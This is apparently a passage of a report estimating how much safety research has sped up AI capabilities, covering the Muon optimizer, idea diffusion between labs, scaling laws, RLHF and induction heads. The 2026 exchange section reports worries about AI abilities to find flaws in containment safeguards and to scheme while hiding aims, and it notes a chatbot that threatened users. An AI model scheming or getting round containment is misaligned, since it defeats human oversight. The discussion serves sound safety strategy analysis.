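These figures show how much earlier the lab gets one method, but the effect on when powerful AI arrives is much smaller. If the method gives a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25 and methods otherwise improve threefold a year, as assumed before, the lab is about 74 days ahead from September to April, after which it is back where it would have been. A milestone arrives 74 days early only if it falls within those seven months. If it is equally likely to fall in any month of the next ten years, the expected acceleration is 74 × 7 ÷ 120, or about four days.

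Four days is still about a hundred times the estimate from Christiano's exponent, which was an hour a year for a typical group of twenty. A group that produces such a method has far more effect than is typical for its size if the leading labs adopt it.

Conjecture rejects the argument that pushing capabilities matters little if others would soon do the same work. Under the formula, the strength of that argument depends on how soon they would do it. If rediscovery in the example took five years instead of seven months, the expected acceleration would be over a month.

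Labs also find the same idea at different times. A paper may repeat something the leading lab has used in secret for a year and still speed up that lab's rivals a lot. In that case, the paper doesn't advance the frontier, but it brings the rivals closer to it.

### Muon's route to a trillion parameters

Muon, an optimizer that came out of small-scale work, shows how fast a new method can be adopted. Keller Jordan, a researcher outside the large labs, developed it with a few collaborators in autumn 2024 and described it in a blog post that December. Muon's development was not safety research, but the team was no bigger than a small safety group.

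Most of a network's parameters sit in matrices, which are grids of numbers. AdamW, the usual optimizer, works out a separate adjustment for each number. Muon adjusts each matrix as a whole. It averages the recent gradients (the changes that would lower the error) into a matrix M, which linear algebra can split into three parts:

M = U S Vᵀ

U and V contain a set of directions, and S contains the strength of the update along each of them. In practice, a few directions are much stronger than the rest. Muon replaces M with an approximation of U Vᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength. Strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1, for example, would all become roughly 1. Jordan suggested that this helps because the weak directions matter for learning but normally contribute little to the update. Computing U and V exactly would be slow, but five rounds of matrix multiplication approximate U Vᵀ closely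 enough and typically add less than 1 per cent to the arithmetic of a training run.

| Date | Where developers used Muon | Parameters | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Public contest to train a small language model quickly | 124 million | 1.35 |
| December 2024 | Jordan's blog post | 1.5 billion | 1.33 |
| February 2025 | Moonshot's first large test | 16 billion, about 3 billion active at a time | about 2 |
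| July 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 | 1 trillion, 32 billion active at a time | no figure |

Moonshot, a Chinese lab, released a trillion-parameter model trained with Muon only nine months after the contest, and must have chosen the optimizer well before the release. But Muon as first published did not work at that scale. The parameters grew too large in long runs, so Moonshot added weight decay, which steadily pulls them towards zero. Moonshot also rescaled the updates so that matrices of different shapes changed at similar rates.

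Moonshot needed another fix to train Kimi K2 with Muon. Attention computes scores for how strongly each word should draw on the others, and under Muon some of these scores grew uncontrollably, which can ruin a training run. Moonshot's engineers shrank the responsible parameters whenever a score passed a set limit. Jordan's team had supplied the idea, and Moonshot, a company with far more chips, made it reliable.

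The size of the gain is uncertain. Moonshot's factor of about 2 came from a series of smaller models. In September 2025, Stanford researchers published a comparison in which they tuned AdamW much more carefully than most studies do. They found that Muon and similar optimizers were better by a factor of about 1.4 for models with 100 million parameters and only 1.1 for models with 1.2 billion. At the assumed rate of threefold a year, a gain of 2 equals seven and a half months of progress, and a gain of 1.1 equals one month.

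It is also hard to say when someone else would have produced Muon. At least two other groups published work on closely related optimizers in September 2024, which suggests that someone would have found it within a year or so. The wait could have been longer, though, because the ingredients had been public for years without anyone turning them into Muon. Google researchers published a related optimizer, Shampoo, in 2018, and another team tried giving all directions equal strength in 2022 but didn't beat a well-tuned standard method.

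### How ideas pass between labs

Moonshot could read about Muon in a blog post, but labs also learn from rivals that publish much less. According to Epoch AI, this happens when researchers gossip, change employers, or reconstruct a rival's method from whatever is public. Epoch AI also suggests that a breakthrough can have a "four minute mile" effect, in which other labs put effort into a problem because they now know it can be solved.

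Academics who wanted to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, knew the broad outline of its design but not the exact architecture or training methods. Within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release, they had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80 per cent on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored about 90. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute to train.

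Reasoning models spread faster still. OpenAI announced the first, o1, in September 2024, and several other labs had their own within months. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic built one in about two weeks. That figure would understate OpenAI's lead, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

In both cases, rivals rebuilt a method that its inventors had not fully described. A safety group that announces a striking result but withholds the details may therefore delay others by only a few months, if they can infer from the result which methods to try.

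Even so, copying takes time and money. A lab that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still have to train a new model, which might take three months, while the rival kept improving. Labs such as MiniMax spend most of their research compute on experiments, which they would hardly do if they could get everything they needed by copying. Epoch AI also cites an economic study of spillovers between firms that work on similar technology, which found that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent when the other firms raise their research spending by 10 per cent. That benefit is far too small to make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

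Labs that lag behind can also catch up without understanding the new method, by training their models on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that this lets a lab reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute. If so, whether a method is published or kept secret makes less difference to a trailing lab than one might expect.

### Open groups and closed labs

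Leading AI labs can learn from outside research more easily than outsiders can learn from theirs. Epoch AI notes that the big labs still follow the academic literature, and that a richer lab can copy a poorer one, especially if the poorer one releases its models openly. Many researchers also move from universities to companies and take their knowledge with them. The leading labs, however, publish much less than they used to. Safety groups usually publish their work, and people who design new architectures have already drawn on these groups' research into induction heads, small mechanisms that let a model continue a repeated pattern.

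A group outside the leading labs usually can't tell whether its finding is new to them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely say which optimizers they use, so outsiders can follow the spread of the Muon optimizer only among developers who publish. If the leading labs already had something similar in 2024, Jordan's post mainly helped the labs behind them. If they didn't, a small team gave the leading labs a better optimizer.

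A lab can combine a published method with secret ones that its inventors don't know about. The published method may then be more useful than the inventors could have measured, or it may add nothing because a secret method already does the same job.

### Most proposals go unused

Unlike Muon, most published proposals have not succeeded. Jordan noted in the blog post that the literature is full of optimizers that were claimed to beat AdamW, often by wide margins, but that hardly anyone adopted. In 2021, researchers at the University of Tübingen listed more than a hundred optimizers and tested fifteen of the most popular. Adam, AdamW's predecessor from 2014, was still among the best choices. The same year, Google researchers tested many published changes to the Transformer in a single codebase and found that most did not meaningfully improve it.

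New methods often look better than they are because researchers spend weeks tuning them but compare them with old methods at default settings. Jordan recommended public contests as a remedy, because competitors have a strong incentive to tune the old method well too. The contest probably helps explain why other developers took Muon seriously so quickly.

This filter lowers the expected speed-up from a typical paper. If one proposal in fifty ends up in a lab's training runs, the expected speed-up from a random proposal falls from the four days in the earlier example to about two hours. A group that has tested its method at several scales against a well-tuned baseline can't rely on that average, because its method has already passed much of the filter.

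A good idea can also take a long time to spread after it becomes public. Players of the text game *AI Dungeon* noticed in 2020 that GPT-3 did better at arithmetic if a character in the story worked through the steps. Google researchers published a paper in November 2021 about having models write out intermediate steps, and another in January 2022 that made "chain of thought" widely known. The labs later trained models to reason this way. This delay probably slowed progress less than some people who want safety researchers to publish less think. They believe the effect was drastic, but the technique gave little benefit to models with fewer than about 100 billion parameters, and in 2020 hardly anyone apart from OpenAI had a larger one.

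### How often others find the same thing

In the early 1960s, the sociologist Robert Merton studied 264 discoveries that two or more scientists had made independently. In about a fifth of cases, the discoveries came within a year of each other, and in nearly another fifth, within two years. But in about a third, they came ten or more years apart, even though the study included only discoveries known to have been made more than once.

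Merton's list leaves out discoveries that only one person made, but his counts allow a rough estimate of how common those were. Suppose scientists make each possible discovery independently, an average of μ times. The number of discoveries made by three people, divided by the number made by two, should be μ ÷ 3. Since 51 ÷ 179 is 0.285, μ is about 0.86. With that value, 63 per cent of the discoveries that anyone makes would have one discoverer and 37 per cent would have more than one. The fit is loose, because the same formula predicts 11 discoveries with four discoverers and Merton found 17.

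The 63 per cent overstates the share of discoveries that the world would have missed without their one discoverer. When a scientist publishes, rivals close to the same result usually drop it or don't write it up, so there is no record of their work. Merton thought that others would have made most discoveries credited to one person if that person had not published.

Some gaps in machine learning have been much shorter. Two teams published the variational autoencoder, a type of model that generates images and other data, in December 2013 and January 2014. In November 2022, Google researchers described a way to speed up language models by having a small model draft several words and the large one check them all at once. A DeepMind team published essentially the same method in February 2023. In autumn 2022, three groups introduced closely related ways of training image generators within about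 a month of each other. Scaling laws also had earlier discoverers.

These cases show that a second team can reach the same idea within weeks when many people work on the same problem with the same tools. They can't show how often this happens, because nobody keeps a list of the ideas that a second team took years to reach. The teams were also working on popular problems, so a safety group that studies a question few others ask has less reason to expect someone else to find the same result within a month.

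### Whether AI labour shortens the wait

AI systems that do research could rediscover ideas faster than people. If they searched three times as fast, an idea that people would find in another twelve months would take four. They probably already rediscover small improvements faster, since nearly all the models in Prime Intellect's test came up with the same successful ideas. If a safety group publishes a small improvement, a lab's own agents would probably have found it within a few days.

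So far, AI labour seems to help a lab more with using a published method than with inventing one. In Owen and Bye's test, the models that had not seen the human method SDPO came nowhere near matching it, and a newer model that probably had seen it did better. As long as this is true, AI labour increases the counterfactual speed-up from a new method, because it brings adoption forward by more than it brings forward rediscovery.

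AI agents may also make labs more likely to use obscure papers. Lab staff have time to try only a small fraction of the papers they see, but agents could read all of them and test thousands of proposals on small models for a few thousand dollars. A method from an obscure paper that nobody used in 2023 could end up in a training run in 2027, after years of having no effect.

If models learn to invent methods as well as they now refine them, others should rediscover large ideas sooner, too. The labs would benefit first, since they have the most compute and can use their best models before anyone else.

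### The 2026 exchange on useful skills

Safety researchers disagreed in 2026 about whether anything they could do easily would be new to the labs. The dispute was about plans to make AI systems better at skills that alignment research needs. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, is pursuing one such plan with researchers at Anthropic. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes three benchmarks for the kind of argument used in philosophy or in thinking about the future of AI, where people lack practical feedback from experiments. According to a MATS research fellowship description, *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, the work concentrates on neglected subjects such as theoretical alignment, AI safety strategy and decision theory.

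A critic of such plans argued that the same weaknesses hold back alignment research and ordinary AI research. Models reason badly about messy questions and are unreliable where nobody can check the answer, so anyone who fixed this would probably speed up both. The critic therefore doubted that such work could be very tractable if the labs had already made all the easy improvements. The critic also warned that techniques spread beyond their original purpose. Asking a model to think step by step, which seemed a harmless way to draw out an ability it already had, led to reasoning models.

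A researcher who works on models' philosophical reasoning replied that there is no contradiction if the overlap is only partial. The researcher imagined a model that is good at mathematics but makes elementary mistakes when it has to do some in a text about consciousness, because it has never done so before. A few examples would fix this, since the model only has to use an existing ability in a new setting. It would become much better at philosophy that involves mathematics without improving at mathematics itself. The researcher had seen something similar while helping to build a set of decision theory questions. Older Claude models sometimes reasoned that one action was better than another "because 0>1", a kind of mistake the researcher did not remember them making elsewhere.

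This answers the critic's doubt well, as the Ainu example also showed. How often real skills can be separated like this is an empirical question. The researcher reported that people who work on capabilities usually find that training on one type of task doesn't carry over very far at smaller scales. They regard step-by-step reasoning as an exception, and the researcher thought that training models to follow instructions was another. The critic had asked for examples of narrow skills that someone had improved without finding a more general technique, and said these would be a reason to change position.

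The researcher conceded that training techniques, unlike collections of examples, generalise by default, but argued that other researchers or a future AI model would find any new technique useful across many tasks anyway. Mainly for this reason, the researcher thought that inventing general techniques was not the best use of a safety group's time.

The researcher was more worried about abilities that would help an AI system seize power but that no company is trying to train. One example was finding flaws in the safeguards that developers use to contain an untrustworthy model. Since nobody else is working on such abilities, others would take a long time to produce them, so a small group could have a large effect.

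williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, turns the idea of separate skills against the plan itself. In williawa's view, weakness at conceptual reasoning is almost independent of a model's overall capabilities, and it is a large part of what makes current systems safe. They are already somewhat misaligned, but too muddled to act on it in a coherent way. If that is right, the work could do serious harm without advancing general capabilities at all. The people behind the plan had considered this and expected conceptual reasoning to speed up safety research more than it speeds up scheming, in which an AI system pursues its own aims while hiding them.

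### What carries over to training science

The exchange was about reasoning skills. The defence that worked best there is the least useful for training science, whose findings tend to apply to whatever a lab wants to train and so overlap heavily with capabilities. The critic's doubt therefore applies again, because a safety group could make such discoveries fairly easily only if the labs had missed some easy and valuable ones.

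The critic, however, did not single out training science as dangerous. The critic suggested studying midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, as a less risky and equally productive alternative to improving models' reasoning. The researcher who replied correctly pointed out that companies also learn about the effects of training from many experiments on alignment training. Labs use midtraining to give their models new abilities, so a systematic account of it would interest them at least as much as a benchmark for philosophy.

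One argument for publishing findings about neural network training is that others would soon have discovered them anyway. This is convincing for some findings but weak for others. Many people inside and outside the labs look for better optimizers and better ways to choose data, so a safety group that finds one is probably only months ahead of somebody else. The labs have less reason to ask which of two equally accurate solutions a network has learned, so it could take years for someone else to make a finding of that kind.

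When no lab is working on a question, the effect of publishing an answer depends on why. A lab that has no use for the answer may never adopt it. But if earlier attempts failed, or nobody at the lab thought of the question, the lab could use the answer in its next training run, years before it would have found it alone. It also helps to distinguish a finding about one behaviour from a general method. A study of how models learn to recognise that they are being tested is closer to the set of decision theory questions, while a method that predicts any ability from small training runs is closer to a new training technique.

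## Scaling laws and human feedback, two projects by OpenAI's safety researchers

In 2020 OpenAI's safety researchers published scaling laws, a general method for predicting large training runs from small ones. The group was small and was studying how networks learn, and its results helped persuade OpenAI to train GPT-3. Scaling laws are therefore the strongest historical evidence against the view that such groups have a negligible effect. Some of the same people had also developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI later used to build ChatGPT. Safety researchers disagree about how much difference that made.

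### How large a batch is useful

The team's work on scaling began with batch size. During training, the algorithm averages the gradient over a batch of examples before it changes the parameters. Engineers can split a batch across many chips, so larger batches let them finish a run sooner. Beyond a certain size, though, more examples barely improve the average, so adding chips saves almost no time.

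McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, showed how to predict that size from a quantity called the gradient noise scale. In its simplest form:

noise scale = total variance of the gradient between single examples ÷ squared length of the average gradient

If single examples give similar gradients, the noise scale is low and a small batch is enough. With a well-chosen step size, the progress from one update is

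progress = greatest possible progress ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

If the noise scale is 1,000, a batch of 100 makes 9 per cent of the greatest possible progress, a batch of 1,000 makes 50 per cent, and a batch of 10,000 makes 91 per cent. Doubling the number of chips nearly halves the training time when the batch is well below 1,000, but mostly wastes money when it is well above.

McCandlish and colleagues compared these predictions with the results of many training runs. Over a full run, the largest efficient batch was about 200 images for recognising handwritten digits and 15,000 for a much harder set of photographs. They estimated it at more than eight million observations for five-a-side matches of the video game Dota 2. The noise scale usually gave the right order of magnitude, though it was ten times too low for one-a-side Dota.

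In OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018), the three researchers wrote that the ability to split batches "significantly affects the speed at which AI capabilities can progress". Harder tasks and better models have higher noise scales, so the researchers expected future developers to be able to use many more chips at once. As a safety rationale, they said that the result made rapid gains in capabilities look more likely, which made safety research more urgent, and that measures like the noise scale could help policymakers anticipate advances in AI. They credited Christiano with "initial ideas" for the project.

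The noise scale probably made little difference by itself. Statisticians had long used similar quantities to choose sample sizes, several earlier papers had applied them to neural networks, and another team carefully tested large batches at the same time. Developers had also raised the batch size for training on the photographs from 8,000 to 64,000 by trial and error. OpenAI's engineers did measure the noise scale to help choose GPT-3's batch size, but they could have found a workable size without it.

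### What the scaling laws told OpenAI to build

The more important result came in January 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured how badly each one predicted the next token (a word or part of a word). When training data was plentiful, the error followed a simple formula:

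error = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ number of parameters)^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters lowered the error by about 5 per cent. Similar formulas held for the amount of training text and for compute, and a tenfold increase in compute lowered the error by about 11 per cent. The trends continued over several orders of magnitude with no sign of levelling off. The shape of the network hardly mattered. Two networks of similar size had errors that differed by less than 3 per cent, although one was roughly 20 times as wide for its depth as the other.

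A developer could therefore expect steady gains from a bigger model without a better design. Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more text. The best model size grew in proportion to compute to the power 0.73, and the best amount of text to the power 0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". Their formulas contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters, so they expected the trend to break down by that size, which was still several hundred times larger than any model they had trained.

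OpenAI's GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), had 175 billion parameters. The largest earlier model of its type had 17 billion, and OpenAI's own GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. Going from GPT-2's size to GPT-3's should lower the error by about 30 per cent according to the formula, as long as there was enough data.

### Why a safety team did this work

Several people who worked on these projects later founded Anthropic, and they explained their reasons in a recorded conversation that Anthropic published. One founder recalled that they did the scaling work on the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI, because forecasts of AI trends would help get people to take safety seriously. Another said the whole reason for making language models bigger was that "the models weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of".

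Anthropic has written that its future founders developed scaling laws in 2019 and that these partly justified training GPT-3. Nick Joseph, who works at Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours that the work "somewhat led to GPT-3".

These recollections come from people whose company depends on its reputation for safety, so they have a reason to stress the safety motive. But the forecasting rationale already appears in the 2018 post, which predates the company. Safety was clearly not the only motive. Amodei told the venture capital firm a16z about earlier work on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu, and described GPT-2 as the point when confidence in scaling set in. In an interview with Fortune (2023), he said the group who left OpenAI believed that models would keep improving with more compute, almost without end, and that they would also need alignment. The 2020 paper ends by recommending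 more research on spreading large models across many chips, and its closing discussion does not mention safety.

The scaling laws were safety research in the sense that a safety team produced them, partly for safety reasons. They also gave companies information they would want before paying for a very large model.

### Earlier discoveries and a mistake

Others had already found much of this. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues used about 50 years of chip time at Baidu to show that error falls as a power of the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Better model designs lowered the whole error curve but did not make it steeper. They pointed out that companies could use such curves to forecast how much data and compute they would need for a given accuracy. They also cited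 a 2016 speech recognition paper, with Amodei as first author, that had found a similar pattern.

Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, came closer still. Four months before the OpenAI paper, they published a formula that covers model size and data together:

error = a ÷ data^α + b ÷ parameters^β + floor

Rosenfeld and colleagues used models with up to a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data to predict the error of the full-sized versions to within about 5 per cent. Kaplan and colleagues mention both papers and say that Rosenfeld's appeared after they had finished their own work.

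OpenAI's researchers trained models with up to about 37 times as many parameters as Rosenfeld's largest language model. They also worked out how to divide a compute budget, which neither earlier team had done. A rival lab could have done both in a few months if its managers had wanted to know the results.

The spending rule also turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that extra compute should be split equally between model size and text. They traced the earlier mistake largely to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it gradually so that it is small by the end of the run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models, whatever the amount of text. When they measured a model's error partway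 through, the learning rate was still high, so the model did worse than it would have if the schedule had been set to end there. This made training on less text seem less effective than it was, which helped lead them to conclude that extra compute should go mainly into model size. Most of their models were also small, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to replicate the weakest of the three methods behind the rule and found errors in the original fit, but the corrected fit supports the equal split.

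| Work | Model size, for 10× compute | Training text, for 10× compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, 2017 (implied) | 2.6× | 3.9× |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 5.4× | 1.9× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 3.2× | 3.2× |

The 2017 row is a rough conversion. Hestness and colleagues looked for the best model size for a given amount of data, regardless of compute, so converting their result requires assuming that compute grows with model size multiplied by data. Even so, their result was closer to DeepMind's than OpenAI's was.

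Between 2020 and 2022, much of the industry followed the wrong rule. GPT-3, Gopher and two other models each used about 300 billion training tokens, although their sizes ranged from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, OpenAI could have used GPT-3's compute to train a model with about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Correcting the rule eliminated this waste, a 3.7-fold gain in the reconstruction described earlier. Labs therefore got less for their money in those two years than they would have with the right rule, though they might not have found it any sooner without Kaplan's paper to improve on.

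Many developers no longer follow DeepMind's rule exactly either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that developers deliberately train on far more text than the equal split would give them. Training a smaller model for longer to reach the same quality costs more, but the model is then cheaper to run for millions of users.

### How much sooner GPT-3 arrived

If the scaling laws sped up AI capabilities, they did so mainly through GPT-3. The size of the speed-up depends on how much the laws contributed to OpenAI's decision to build GPT-3 and on when someone else would have built a similar model.

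The trend before GPT-3 suggests that if OpenAI hadn't built it, somebody else would soon have trained a model as large. The largest language models grew from 100 million parameters in mid-2018 to 17 billion in February 2020, doubling about every 2.7 months. At that rate, somebody would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion in November 2020, six months after OpenAI published it. It could easily have taken longer, because each doubling costs more than the last and OpenAI had contributed to the trend.

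Other companies' behaviour suggests a wait of a year or more. The three models in DeepMind's list that were at least as large as GPT-3 came out between August and December 2021, after their developers had seen GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer, at a time when doctoral students at leading universities considered ten chips a luxury. Some colleagues doubted that it would work or wanted to scale up more gradually. Hao also reports that Google's head of AI research urged the company to pool its compute for one giant model after GPT-3, but its leaders refused until ChatGPT alarmed them.

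The contribution of the scaling laws is harder to judge. Amodei and Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, already believed in scaling and might have gone ahead anyway. But a formula that forecast the result must have made such an expensive gamble easier to defend. With guesses for both quantities:

| Case | GPT-3 came sooner by | Share due to scaling laws | Speed-up from scaling laws |
|---|---|---|---|
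| Low | 6 months | 10% | 18 days |
| Middle | 12 months | 25% | 3 months |
| High | 24 months | 50% | 12 months |

These figures describe how much sooner large language models arrived. The effect on very powerful AI is probably smaller. If it is half as large, in line with Christiano's guess about early gains, the range is nine days to six months.

Ten people wrote the 2020 paper. Using Christiano's exponent of 0.31, ten full-time capabilities researchers in a field of 1,000 would together speed up the field by about 27 hours with a year's work. Even a speed-up of nine days is eight times that. Headcount is therefore a very poor guide to what this group achieved, unless the scaling laws had almost no influence on the decision to train GPT-3, which is unlikely given the founders' own statements.

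### Whether a deliberate bet counts

Christiano regards GPT-3 as a deliberate advance in capabilities, not a side effect of safety research. That is a good reason not to use it as evidence about safety researchers who only publish papers. A group of twenty people outside the labs cannot turn its own finding into a model that needs ten thousand chips, and most safety research does not lead anyone to request them. Safety researchers also did not invent the underlying technology. Google researchers invented the Transformer, and Alec Radford at OpenAI trained one to predict text and then adapted it to other tasks, in work unconnected to alignment.

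But the scaling laws themselves were measurements of how training works, made by people who wanted to forecast AI progress. The deliberate step, training GPT-3, came afterwards, partly because of those measurements. If a lab's managers had trained GPT-3 after reading the same results in a paper by an outside safety group, people would call the speed-up a side effect, even though the results would have been just as useful to the lab.

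The case also weakens the premise that safety groups do not aim at capabilities. If the founders remember correctly, this group wanted stronger models for its safety research, so its work aimed at both. A similar group could also decide that it needs stronger models. Christiano's distinction supports the claim only for groups that do not plan to pursue stronger models and whose findings do not give others a reason to scale up.

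### Human feedback and ChatGPT

The safety team wanted stronger models to use with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and four colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used RLHF to teach programs to play simple video games and control simulated robots. People had to judge less than 1 per cent of what the programs did.

For a language model, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, called a reward model, to give each answer a score r, so that

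chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If A scores two points more than B, people should prefer A about 88 per cent of the time. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that score highly. This can teach a model to be helpful or polite without anyone writing a rule for it.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained this way, in November 2022. Two months later Christiano defended the earlier research. He argued that RLHF mattered little for revenue, because imitation learning, in which a model copies good answers, worked nearly as well. He also argued that others would have developed RLHF anyway. He had talked to many people at OpenAI before starting the work, and thought it was never plausible that nobody would apply reinforcement learning to language models.

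A critic replied that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities, and credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Others thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was free and easy to use.

Comparisons between models did not settle this. OpenAI had released one version of its model trained to imitate highly rated answers and, months later, another trained with RLHF. Christiano called the improvement real but modest, and OpenAI may also have changed the training data. The chatbot that Microsoft launched in its Bing search engine in February 2023 insulted and threatened some users. The critic saw this behavior as a sign of what happens without RLHF, but was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft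 had trained the chatbot.

The two sides disagreed less about the numbers than about the principle. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would add 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano thought this might bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Christiano guessed that the ChatGPT release as a whole brought it forward by one to four weeks. The critic thought each extra dollar would speed up general AI three to five times as much as an average dollar, because more of the extra money would go directly to that goal. Applying that multiplier to Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks gives three to ten weeks.

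$10 billion now looks far too low an estimate of the investment that followed ChatGPT. OpenAI alone plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. But a similar boom would probably have started without ChatGPT, since other companies were close to having similar products. Anthropic had trained a similar assistant well before ChatGPT's release and kept it for research, and Google had a conversational model with 137 billion parameters. Christiano argued that critics should blame the publicity around the release, because safety research that makes a product more useful has little effect on the pace of progress by comparison. This is a reasonable point about blame, but OpenAI could release a chatbot to the public only once it behaved well enough, and RLHF helped with that.

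Christiano's judgement that RLHF was of secondary importance has only partly held up. In 2023 Stanford researchers showed that the reinforcement learning step could be replaced by training directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model, and Meta used their method for Llama 3. But the comparisons became a standard part of training chatbots, and reinforcement learning later became central to reasoning models, mostly with rewards from automatic checks instead of people. Christiano had expected reinforcement learning to become more important over time.

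Others would probably have developed RLHF if OpenAI's safety team hadn't, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Anthropic published work on a chatbot trained with RLHF in April 2022, and DeepMind published its own in September. However, both projects had leaders who had come from OpenAI's safety team, so they are evidence of how quickly a method spreads when people change employers, but not much evidence of how long unconnected researchers would have taken to think of it.

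If ChatGPT brought the boom forward by six months, RLHF was responsible for a quarter of this, and half of RLHF's share lasted until powerful AI arrived, then RLHF sped up powerful AI by about three weeks. This rough estimate is more than Christiano's figures imply for RLHF alone and less than the critic feared. It would be considerably smaller if OpenAI's other researchers would have developed the method within months anyway.

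### Founding companies

Some critics think these estimates of how much safety researchers have sped up AI should count companies as well as findings, and that the companies matter more. People worried about AI risk helped to found OpenAI and Anthropic, which have produced a large part of the last decade's progress in capabilities.

The three people who wrote the noise scale paper all co-founded Anthropic. Four of the company's seven founders were among the ten people who wrote the 2020 scaling paper. In a podcast by the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from AI and other technologies, the founders introduced their team as people known for GPT-3 and scaling laws, as well as for safety research. The research had given them a reputation, a plan and experience of working together, all of which help a new company raise money and hire.

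A whole company affects progress far more than a typical research group does. Suppose Anthropic does a fifth of all frontier research and, without it, half of its people and money would have gone to other labs. The field would then have 10 per cent less effort. With Christiano's exponent of 0.31, progress would be about 3 per cent slower, or 12 days a year, compared with the hour a year estimated earlier for a typical group of twenty. The true figure could be higher, because that exponent describes adding people without adding compute, and Anthropic added both. Competition from Anthropic may also have pushed other labs to move faster.

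Defenders reply that this happened under conditions that no longer exist. In the 2010s most machine learning researchers did not take general AI seriously, but safety researchers did. Although they were a small part of the field, they were therefore a much larger share of the people trying to build general AI. Now every major lab is pursuing it, with tens of billions of dollars a year, so one more person who believes in it adds little.

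This argument is convincing about scaling, because by 2026 the industry already believes that larger models are worth paying for, but it is less convincing about ideas the industry does not yet accept. A critic argued that many researchers talk about general AI because it has become respectable, while people who think for themselves about where AI is heading work out what to build next. The critic gave the example of AI that improves itself, which Anthropic's staff took more seriously than most of their rivals did, and thought this had helped Anthropic catch up from far behind. If the critic is right, safety researchers can still speed up the field by being early to the next important idea.

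Counting papers would miss nearly all of this. The 2020 scaling paper would add one to the count whether or not its authors went on to train GPT-3 or start a company. Measuring the compute-equivalent gain of each method would be little better. The paper's rule for dividing compute was less efficient than DeepMind's, so by that measure its main practical recommendation held developers back. The paper's larger effect was to give funders a reason to spend more on bigger models.

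## Induction heads and the search for alternatives to attention

In March 2022 Anthropic published a study of how language models learn to use the earlier parts of a text. Its 26 authors included Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei, who had also co-written the scaling laws paper. This time researchers outside the company, mostly at universities, used the finding to design new models, so the case is closer to a pure side effect of safety research than GPT-3 was.

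### What an induction head does

Induction heads let a Transformer continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later repeats "The cat". The mechanism makes "sat" more likely as the next word. It needs two attention heads, the units that carry information from one token to another:

1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token a note of the token before it, so "sat" carries the note "after cat".
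2. When the model reaches the second "cat", a head in a later layer finds the token with the note "after cat", which is "sat", and raises its probability.

In symbols, the rule is [A][B] … [A] → [B]. It works for any A and B, even random tokens that never occurred together in training.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked 34 Transformers through training to see when such heads form. They also measured in-context learning, the ability to predict later tokens better by using earlier ones, as the difference in error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. The heads formed and in-context learning improved abruptly in the same short period, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The difference in error was below 0.15 before this period and stayed at about 0.4 after it, whatever the model's size. Because the error is a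 logarithm, a difference of 0.4 means that a model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.

The change was large enough to show as a bump in the overall error curve. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared earlier in the text, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

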